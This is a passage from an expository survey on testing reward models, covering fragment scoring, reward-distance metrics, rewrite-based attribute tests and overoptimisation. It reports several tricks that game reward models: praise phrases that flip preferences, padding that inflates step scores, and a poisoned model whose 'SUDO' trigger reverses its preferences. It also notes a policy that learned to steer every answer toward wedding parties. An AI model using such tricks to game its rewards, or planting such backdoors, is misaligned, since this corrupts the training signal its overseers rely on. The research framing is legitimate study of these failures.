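The theorem describes what the loss permits, which may differ from what training produces. Rashid and colleagues checked what a trained reward model does, using 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They left a quarter of the pairs complete and cut the rest to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. Excluding ties, the reward model agreed with them on 80% of the complete pairs but only 43% to 50% of the shortened ones, which is about chance. This is weak evidence, because there were at most ten pairs at each length. People also find fragments hard to judge, so some of the disagreement may come from the human judgments.

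Their other results suggest that fragment scores do contain useful information. Summaries written with ARGS averaged 1.57 on a separate reward model, compared with −0.11 for ordinary sampling. ARGS always takes the highest-scoring token, which may account for part of the gain, but arbitrary guidance probably wouldn't help this much.

Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model on fragments too. Each fragment gets the label of the response it came from, so the opening of a preferred summary counts as preferred to the opening of the rejected one. With enough data and a flexible enough model, σ(r(a) − r(b)) then equals the probability that raters prefer the complete response beginning with a to the one beginning with b. A fragment's score therefore predicts how responses that start with it turn out. Like counterfactual training on masked text, this method includes the altered inputs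 in the training loss. When both methods always chose the top token, training on fragments raised the average score for summaries from 1.57 to 2.06, but the methods tied on dialogue.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten public reward models to score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including words in many languages, parts of words, pieces of code, emoji and blank space.

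Reward models that perform similarly on a standard benchmark ranked the tokens quite differently. Of two models from the same developer, one ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while the other ranked "freedom" and "opportunity" highly. The lowest-ranked tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence in the first model and mostly pieces of code in the second. Both models also ranked some terms for minority groups near the bottom.

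Christian and colleagues found that in all ten models, most tokens had low scores and a few had much higher ones. In eight, scores rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher on average, and five models were more sensitive to differences among them. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, this effect was significant in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question.

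All the replies answer the same question, so the undetermined constant c(x) cancels when their scores are compared, but it can differ between questions. Christian and colleagues observe that the best replies they found to the "worst thing" question had lower scores than the best replies to the other questions. For a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, that gap could be a difference in c(x).

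The one-token format also makes the low end of the ranking hard to interpret. "Love" is a reasonable reply to a question that asks for one word, but raters have probably never had to choose between a slur and a piece of code as the greatest thing ever, so the order of such tokens depends mostly on how the model generalises. Christian and colleagues suggest that the slurs reflect training for harmlessness and the code reflects training for helpfulness. That is possible, but the ranking alone is weak evidence for it. Each model may likewise give few high scores only because few tokens are sensible answers.

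The reward models' preference for common words fits Hase and colleagues' argument, made about importance scores, that a model's earlier tendencies matter more on unfamiliar inputs. Christian and colleagues think the preference comes from the language model on which each reward model was built. Reward models built on the same language model also agreed with each other slightly more than their benchmark rankings predicted. A study restricted to ordinary, full-length responses might find less influence from the underlying language model.

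Formatting can matter more than word choice. In the smallest model, the top single words scored around 4.6. A search over three-token replies to the same question found one that scored 9.4, made of two asterisks, "LIFE" and a full stop. Many chat responses use asterisks for bold text, so the reward model may have been responding to a feature of normal responses that a single word lacks.

Strange tokens don't fully explain the disagreement between models. Christian and colleagues also had the models rank more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from a website where visitors choose which of two items they rank higher. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.55 between two reward models, meaning they agreed on about 78% of pairs, and 0.29 between a reward model and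 the website's visitors, meaning they agreed on about 65%.

The low scores for minority groups also appeared in this test. Visitors ranked "Black people" at about 203, while the average model ranking was 6,591. Christian and colleagues suggest that such terms appear disproportionately often in responses that raters rejected, so reward models learn to penalise the terms themselves. The replication makes a real bias more likely, but naming any group of people is an odd answer to the question. Scoring ordinary sentences that differ only in the group they mention would show more directly how the bias affects normal responses.

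### Comparing reward functions on impossible events

Ranking a list of replies measures disagreement only on that list. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for its actions, researchers have looked for more general ways to compare reward functions. Here a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the agent's transition from state s to state s′ after taking action a.

Two reward functions can give different numbers and still lead to the same best behaviour. Suppose each state s has a value Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every transition from s to s′ leaves the best policy unchanged. Developers use this method, called potential shaping, to give an agent more frequent feedback, for example by rewarding it for getting closer to a goal. A useful comparison of reward functions should therefore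 ignore differences that come only from shaping.

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes shaping by converting each reward function to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are states drawn independently from a dataset, A is a randomly drawn action, and E is the average over these draws. The three averages cancel any potentials in the first term. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised reward functions over a set of transitions and converts it to a distance:

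distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 between reward functions that differ only by shaping, an added constant or a positive scale factor, and 1 between exact opposites.

EPIC draws S′ without regard to the starting state, so it evaluates rewards for transitions that cannot happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A ten-by-ten grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but fewer than 400 of them are possible moves for an agent that moves one square at a time. A handwritten reward formula may handle the other pairs sensibly, but a learned one has had no training on them.

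Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to draw states that the agent could reach:

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state reachable from s in one step, and S″ is a state reachable from s′ in one step. The last term can still be off-distribution, because it pairs S′ with S″, which may not be reachable from S′ in one step. Suppose an agent in a corridor moves from square 5 to square 6. From 5 it could have gone to 4 or 6, and from 6 it can go to 5 or 7. The last term therefore includes an impossible jump from 4 to 7, though this is much less extreme than a jump from 2 to 90, which EPIC might include.

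Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances in two simulations, one where an agent avoids bouncing balls on its way to a goal and one where it controls a robotic arm. They measured how far several reward functions were from the true one, then trained an agent on each and recorded its true reward. The table shows distances for transitions produced by random actions. An agent trained on the true reward function earned 9.6 in the first simulation and 82.4 in the second.

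| Reward function | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: agent's reward | Arm: EPIC | Arm: DARD | Arm: agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but random on impossible transitions | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from reward values, including impossible transitions | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
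| Learned from preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In the arm simulation, EPIC rated the reward function learned from preferences as closer to the true one than the function learned from reward values, although agents trained on it did far worse. DARD ranked the two correctly. EPIC's distances fell sharply when the researchers included impossible transitions in training, which is the clearest evidence that such transitions caused its errors. The size of the effect in the ball simulation is less informative, because the researchers chose input features that they expected to cause trouble on impossible transitions.

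Wulfe and colleagues accept that EPIC could reasonably assign a large distance to two reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions if the environment might change. DARD assumes that the environment will stay much the same and that the researcher has a good model of it. It also works poorly where all the transitions near a state have almost the same reward, because noise in the learned function can then dominate the comparison.

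In practice, researchers may know rewards only for the transitions in a dataset, and many possible transitions will be missing. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show how this affects EPIC in an example with eight states. They generated 1,000 reward functions that differed only in shaping, so all of them should have had the same standard form. The standard deviation of the results was 0 with every transition available, 2.84 with about a third missing, and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

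Their method, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), uses more averages:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ contains states that follow s′, and S₂ contains states that follow s. S₃ contains the starting states of all transitions in the dataset, and S₄ contains their next states. S₅ and S₆ contain states that follow those in S₁ and S₂, respectively. The extra terms cancel the shaping that would otherwise remain. The last two terms still pair states that may not follow each other, but some of these pairs are likely to be in the data, because S₄ includes S₁ and S₃ includes S₂.

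Nyanhongo and colleagues derive upper limits on the error that remains from shaping, relative to the size of the rewards. SRRD's limit is one third of EPIC's, and DARD's is two thirds of EPIC's. The proof assumes that almost all transitions that follow the environment's natural order are present. A lower limit also does not guarantee a smaller error. In their experiments on a 20-by-20 grid, SRRD needed fewer transitions than the other methods to recognise equivalent reward functions. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, EPIC did little better than a comparison that did not remove shaping.

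### Deleting or swapping the question

Deleting the question from a reward model's input changes the prompt, so under Bradley–Terry training the change in score would include an undetermined constant. The mathematical reward models that Xu and colleagues tested avoid this problem because they learned from correctness labels. If z is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, training reduces

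loss = −[z · log r(x, y) + (1 − z) · log(1 − r(x, y))]

If 70% of solutions of a certain kind are correct, this loss is lowest when they score 0.7. But the labels apply to solutions paired with their questions, so they don't determine the score of a solution without its question.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect on best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring solution becomes the answer. They repeated the selection after deleting the question from the reward model's input, and again after replacing it with a question from a different problem. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on four sets of mathematics problems.

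| What the reward model received | Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | Skywork 7B, N = 16 | Llama 8B, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Solution with its question | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 |
| Solution alone | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 |
| Solution with another question | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 |

For the smaller Skywork model, deleting the question reduced the gain from selection by 0.4 points, about a fifth of the 2.1 points gained with the question. For the Llama model, deletion reduced the gain by 3 points out of 10.4.

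Swapping the question removed nearly all of the larger Skywork model's benefit and made the Llama model slightly worse than no selection. This suggests that both models use the question, since a reward model that ignored it would have chosen the same solutions in every condition.

Xu and colleagues attribute both results to reward models scoring consistency. A solution can be internally consistent on its own but is inconsistent with the wrong question.

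Another explanation is that the solution reveals the question, much as answer options can reveal a missing multiple-choice question. A solution that begins "Each of the 16 boxes holds 12 pens, so there are 16 × 12 = 192 pens" contains almost everything needed to check it. A reward model could therefore use the question whenever it is present and still do well when it is absent. A good judge of correctness would also produce the swap result. If every solution answers the wrong question, all of them should score close to zero, and the small remaining differences would be weak evidence of which one solved the original problem. Selection should then be close to random, with accuracy near the level without a reward model. The Llama model's 0.8-point shortfall is small enough to fit this explanation.

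In another test, the researchers replaced the numbers in each question with random ones and measured the absolute change in score, |r − r*|. On school mathematics problems, this caused larger changes than deleting or swapping the question. A large change can be correct, although the researchers describe these changes as errors. Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 to the solution about pens. If the question now mentions 7 boxes, the solution is wrong, so a good reward model should lower its score to nearly zero. The absolute change doesn't show whether the score moved in the right direction.

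The drop in accuracy after a deletion also doesn't show how unfamiliar the resulting input was. The Skywork models learned to score solutions step by step, so the first half of a solution is a familiar kind of input for them, and the second half alone is less familiar. Yet the smaller Skywork model's accuracy was 64.6% with only the first half and 65.5% with only the second. The first half probably did no better because it leaves out the final answer and any later mistakes.

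These results show that the reward models use the question when one is present, at least to detect a mismatch, but not how well they understand it. A better test would pair the same solution with two similar questions, one that it answers correctly and one that it doesn't, so that both inputs are complete, and check which pair gets the higher score.

### Rewriting a response twice

Many questions about reward models concern general attributes of a response, such as whether longer answers score higher because they are longer. Comparing average scores for long and short responses does not answer this, because long responses may also be more detailed or better organised. A researcher could instead ask a language model to lengthen a response without changing anything else, but language models often make other edits too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly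 always corrected typing errors, whatever they had asked it to change.

Their solution is to rewrite each response twice. Let W be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it does not, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of response y that sets the attribute to w. For a response that has the attribute, RATE calculates

δ = R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

For a response that lacks it, RATE calculates

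δ = R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average of δ over all responses estimates the effect of the attribute. The comparison uses only outputs of the rewriting model, never the original text, so both versions should share the model's stylistic tendencies.

Reber and colleagues tested a reward model on an attribute that should not affect its score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. The reward model gave one of these reviews a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6.

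single rewrite: −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

RATE: −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

The single rewrite wrongly makes it look as if starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate and the simple comparison of averages both moved further from zero as the researchers added more errors. The RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

The proof that RATE gives the right answer on average relies on two assumptions. The first is that unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, GPT-4o must be as likely to correct errors when it makes a review positive as when it makes it negative. The second is that the reward is a sum:

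R = (part that depends on the attribute and on features that rewriting never changes) + (part that depends on features that rewriting may change)

Under these assumptions, the second part has the same average in both versions, so it cancels. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions to show that the method can work, and do not claim that they always hold.

On public reward models, RATE estimated smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the simple comparison did, and larger effects of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. They also found that a reward model designed to reduce this preference had improved less than it first appeared.

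The first assumption is also doubtful for length. One response in the paper's data described leaving the website Digg. GPT-4o shortened it and then lengthened it again, adding a remark that the change had been "quite a journey". Suppose length itself has no effect on the score, but lengthening adds filler that lowers the score by one point, and shortening adds none. The longer version in every comparison then contains filler, and RATE estimates an effect of −1. The filler penalty could hide a real preference for length.

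The second assumption fails if the effect of an attribute depends on something that rewriting changes. Suppose a reward model scores positive reviews one point higher than negative ones when the text is tidy, but scores them equally when the text is full of errors. For a collection of untidy reviews, the true effect is 0, but RATE's estimate is 1 because it compares only tidy rewrites. That estimate would be accurate for text in GPT-4o's style, but not for the distribution of reviews the researcher started with.

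Some rewrites are strange enough to mislead by themselves. In a sentiment test, one response recommended bouillabaisse as "one great example" of a seafood soup, although the dataset labeled the response negative. GPT-4o rewrote it to be positive, calling the soup a wonderful example, and then rewrote that version to be negative, calling the soup a disappointing one. The original scored 0.100, the positive rewrite 0.102 and the negative rewrite 0.051. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.002, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives 0.052, mostly because the last version is a poor answer to someone who asked about soup. The unintended change depended on the direction of the rewrite, since making the response negative also made it unhelpful, but making it positive did not make it noticeably more helpful.

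Reber and colleagues read samples to find cases like this and recommend using attributes that are well defined for the whole dataset. Their experiment with typing errors suggests also checking whether the estimate moves when a known correlation is added to the data. This would reveal errors that fail to cancel in the original responses. It would miss filler that the rewriting model adds whenever it lengthens a text, because the filler would bias the estimate by the same amount at every level of correlation.

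## When an unusual input is the right test

Unusual inputs are the right test for claims about how a model behaves on such inputs, though they can mislead a researcher who wants to know how it ordinarily works. A security tester, for example, wants to know whether any prompt makes a model reveal a password. A developer wants to know whether a reward model's scores will still be meaningful after training has pushed responses towards high scores. Ordinary inputs are poor evidence in both cases, because attackers choose unusual inputs deliberately and training can reach them by trial and error.

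### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one, but reverses the ranking when someone adds "This response is helpful and safe" to the incorrect answer. How much this result shows depends on the claim being tested.

One example, however strange the input, proves that a reward model can fail under a given kind of manipulation and refutes any claim that the model withstands it. A failed attempt shows much less, because it rules out only one input. Evidence that a model is robust depends on how hard someone has searched for a failure without finding one.

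Estimating how often a failure occurs in a population requires a sample of cases, such as the conversations that OpenAI replays to forecast misbehaviour in ordinary use. A single input that triggers the failure shows only that the rate is above zero, provided that input can occur in the population, and an attempt that doesn't trigger it shows almost nothing about the rate.

A single result, whether positive or null, is weak evidence about the mechanism. In Liu and Chen's experiments, some patches produced the expected answer through planted units that were inactive on every test prompt. A null result can also mislead. In GPT-2, backup heads compensated for most of the damage from removing three other heads.

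A sensitivity claim is about how much an output depends on a feature. The switch proves that the added sentence mattered for this pair of answers. Measuring the sentence's average effect on ordinary responses would take many responses and a way to hold their other features steady, which RATE attempts by rewriting each response twice. Even if there had been no switch, the sentence might still matter for a pair with closer scores.

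### Training as a search for unusual responses

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early example of training that went wrong in this way. Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model too far against a reward model for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually high, and the language model learned to steer its response to any prompt towards one. A test confined to typical responses might never have included a wedding party, which is an unlikely reply to most prompts, but training made it the typical response. Optimisation changes the reference distribution, so a reward model's scores for responses that were rare before training can determine what every user sees.

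Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. They then optimised a language model's responses to score well on a proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

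They optimised in two ways: best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights. To measure how far the policy (the language model, including any selection step) had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = average over the new policy's responses y of log(p_new(y) / p_start(y))

If the new policy writes only responses that are now ten times as likely as before, KL is log 10 ≈ 2.3. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d = √KL, these formulas fitted the gold score:

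best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples, and returns to zero at d = 5. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their gold scores fell more slowly.

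Part of the gap between the two scores would appear even without unusual inputs. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, selecting responses with high proxy scores also selects for high noise. When the gold score and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score adds only half a point of gold score on average. But if both are normally distributed, the average gold score would never fall as the proxy score rose. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses leaving the proxy's training distribution. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the rated data but stop improving beyond a certain length. They infer this explanation from the shape of the curve, and accept that other kinds of noise could also produce a fall.

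Best-of-n selection never leaves the support of the starting policy, because that policy generated every candidate. The winner among 60,000 responses is very rare under the policy, but still within its support. A response can therefore mislead a reward model just because it is improbable.

### Low error on the rated responses

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show that a reward model can have a low error on the data distribution and still produce a policy with high regret, meaning its true reward is far below the best achievable. They attribute this mainly to the shift in distribution during optimisation.

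A reward model with a low average error can still lead to a policy with high regret. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, the best response earns 0.9, and a worthless response, which earns 0, makes up one in 10,000 responses in the data. A reward model that scores the worthless response 1 and everything else correctly has an average error of 0.0001. A policy that fully maximises the score produces the worthless response every time, so its regret is 0.9.

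More generally, if a response makes up a share p of the data and the average error is ε, the error on that response can be as large as ε/p. In the example, an average error of 0.00001 would limit the error on the worthless response to 0.1. This fits the paper's result that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But Fluri and colleagues also prove that for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions allow a large regret. A particular long response may have a probability far below one in a billion, so the necessary error is probably too low to achieve for language models.

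They find similar problems when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. In the example, a policy that writes the worthless response half the time has a KL divergence of only 3.9 from that starting point, about the same as the KL from choosing the best of 135 samples. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty worked much like stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

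### How far more ratings extend the safe range

Collecting more ratings helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that M comparisons can support when a policy may move a divergence K from its start:

largest gain ≈ constant × √(min(log M, K))

The reasoning is similar to that for picking the best of many random draws. In the simplified model, each response has an independent, normally distributed quality, and comparisons give no information about responses that weren't compared. The best of m such draws exceeds the average by roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations, so each further gain requires many more comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, the policy can move further, but the ratings provide no more information about which direction to move in.

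Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on the amount of data, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak score closely followed √(log M) (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy). That 500-fold increase raises √(log M) by only 40%. Plain log M fitted almost as well (R² = 0.990), so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. They leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training for future work.

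Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on preferences, and finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also describes how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' responses. Over-optimisation can also occur when responses are scored against a rubric, or list of criteria. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. The gold score came from a different benchmark, so unfamiliar questions as well as unfamiliar responses may have contributed to the decline.

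Even a rising gold score can hide a problem. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that when researchers optimised a robot's behaviour against a reward model that judges images, the robot succeeded at its task more often, but one specific kind of failure also increased.

The usual remedy is to collect new ratings on the optimised policy's responses, including the unusual ones, and retrain the reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd·log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

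### Changing responses without changing which is better

Full training runs are expensive, so researchers also test reward models by editing pairs of responses that people have already compared. If the better response is still better after the edits, the reward model should score it higher. Whether a failure matters in practice depends partly on whether users, attackers or an optimiser would produce such edits.

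*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 reward models on ten kinds of edit. Five changed the prompt by adding quotation marks, extra spaces, typos, a random username or a random web link. The other five changed the responses by replacing words with synonyms, lengthening the text, adding formatting, translating it, or both translating and formatting it. For each pair of responses, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry probability to measure how much the reward model's confidence in the better response fell. They then tested whether the average fall was larger than chance would explain.

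On ordinary chat, their table shows that confidence fell significantly with both prompt and response edits for 15 models, with response edits alone for seven, and with neither for four. Translation significantly lowered confidence in 22 models, synonyms in 20 and the random link in 13. Their effect size is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls, so it partly measures how consistent the falls are. An average fall of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives an effect size of 0.5, although a fall of 0.01 would rarely reverse a preference.

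Users make typing errors and paste links, and language models often write long, formatted answers, so these edits test realistic conditions. A translated reply to an English question is less natural. To test whether the weaknesses affect training, Zang and colleagues trained language models against five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones, with and without the edits. Higher risk scores correlated with worse results from the edited training (ρ = −0.881). But they instructed the language models to write in the edited styles, so the experiment shows what happens when such responses are common, not whether training would produce them without that instruction.

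*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses edits chosen to cause failures. One method finds the words with the most influence on the scores, has GPT-4o rephrase them, and repeats this until the preference flips, up to 15 times. Another adds praise to the worse response and a warning, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", to the better one. It tries up to five pairs of phrases and stops at the first flip. The table gives the percentage of initially correct preferences that flipped.

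| Reward model | Harmlessness: rephrased | Harmlessness: phrases added | Truthfulness: rephrased | Truthfulness: phrases added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 41.0 | 36.0 | 63.1 | 85.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen 4B | 37.8 | 33.1 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Beaver 7B | 53.2 | 76.0 | 60.0 | 99.4 |
| Poisoned 7B | 30.7 | 26.6 | 27.7 | 23.9 |

These are success rates for a search, and the paper's stated aim is to show that instability exists, so they would be poor estimates of how often ordinary rewording changes a preference. Before any edit, the first three models also got only 14% to 28% of the truthfulness pairs right, so some of their correct preferences may have been narrow and easy to flip.

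An optimiser could easily learn to add praise to its own responses, so half of the phrase test is realistic. It would have no reason to add a warning that a good response is misleading, and a person might reasonably think less of a response with that warning. Adding praise alone would give a clearer result. The test of the last model in the table addresses a different threat. Its makers had corrupted 10% of its training data so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its preferences, and inserting that word flipped 92.5% of the harmlessness pairs. Users would almost never type "SUDO" in a prompt, but an attacker who knew about the backdoor would, so natural prompts would be the wrong test.

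A third set of tests covers process reward models, which score each step of a solution. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) used 4,687 solutions to mathematics problems, about half with a deliberate error. They padded the solutions with redundant steps, reordered steps that did not depend on each other, or added expressions of confidence such as "clearly". The table shows how strongly each model's original scores correlated with correctness, and the percentage of solutions whose score rose by more than a tenth after each edit.

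| Process reward model | Original correlation | Padding | Reordering | Confident words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 22.4 | 32.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 0.434 | 47.6 | 21.5 | 13.9 |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 11.8 | 30.2 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math | 0.395 | 38.8 | 15.1 | 8.1 |

Padding can work by simple arithmetic. If the score for a solution is the average over its k steps, adding m steps changes it by

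m/(k + m) × (average score of the added steps − average score of the original steps)

Adding two redundant steps that average 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises a solution's mean score from 0.6 to 0.7. An optimiser could plausibly find this trick, since it only has to repeat itself. Padding raised the score of more than a fifth of solutions but lowered Math-Shepherd's average score by 0.027. A policy that padded every solution would therefore lower its average score, though it might raise it by learning when to pad. Shihab and colleagues did not test an optimiser that adapts to the scores, so their results show that the opportunity exists but not whether training would exploit it.

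Neutral filler served as a control for the worry that any strange input might confuse the models. It lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation with correctness by only 0.012, compared with 0.128 for padding and 0.152 for reordering. The reordering result is less certain because human checkers judged 11.3% of a sample of reordered solutions invalid, and a lower score for an invalid solution would be correct. The checkers read only 500 edited solutions in all, so some invalid ones probably remain. RLHFlow's apparent robustness means little because its scores hardly tracked correctness even before the edits.

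### Using failures as training data

Searching for extreme cases can also help repair a reward model. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) take a language model trained to write responses that people prefer and use the reward model to guide which tokens it chooses, as ARGS does, but towards lower scores. The result should be a good, fluent response that gets a low score from the reward model. A reversed version searches for bad responses with high scores.

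This method relies on the reward model's scores for unfinished text, which may be arbitrary after training. That matters less in a search, because the complete response is checked at the end. The method was better at finding good responses with low scores than making random edits or asking another language model to change named attributes. Methods that chose inputs without using the reward model missed failures specific to that model.

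Pathmanathan and Huang then searched for failures around the 5% of training pairs they considered most influential, and trained a new reward model with the corrected cases included. The new model was more robust on average to added length, capital letters, repetition and misspellings, and it maintained its accuracy on ordinary pairs. The search had not specifically targeted those four changes, so the benefit seems to extend beyond the failures it found.

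### One score for realistic and adversarial cases

Extreme tests are harder to interpret when a benchmark mixes them with ordinary ones. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 language models on 904 scenarios in six categories, including honesty, corrigibility (accepting human correction) and robustness to attack. Another language model scored each response from 1 to 5. Human reviewers rated 100 of the scenarios an average of 3.86 out of 5 for plausibility. Petrova and Burden explain that some scenarios are deliberate attacks, such as attempts to persuade a model to abandon its rules or to attribute to it statements it never made, and call these essential for evaluating alignment.

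It is right to include attacks, but the overall score combines how well a model resists them with how well it behaves otherwise. Robustness accounts for 75 of the scenarios. Suppose one model averages 3.4 on those and 4.6 on the rest, while another averages 4.5 on both. If every scenario counts equally, both score 4.5 overall, even though the second resists attacks far better. This matters in practice because robustness was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which came first overall with 4.66, scored 4.88 on safety and 4.03 on robustness.

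Petrova and Burden found that models good at one behaviour tended to be good at others, with a single factor explaining 60.2% of the variation. This gives some support to ranking models by overall score. However, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 90% pass rate does not estimate how often the model behaves well in use, because the benchmark's designers chose the proportion of attacks. A high pass rate also does not show that a model withstands attack, since an attacker needs only one prompt that works and can reuse it. Petrova and Burden publish the results for each scenario, so other researchers can assess behaviour in use and resistance to attack separately. The category scores separate them only partly, because scenarios outside the robustness category also apply escalating pressure.
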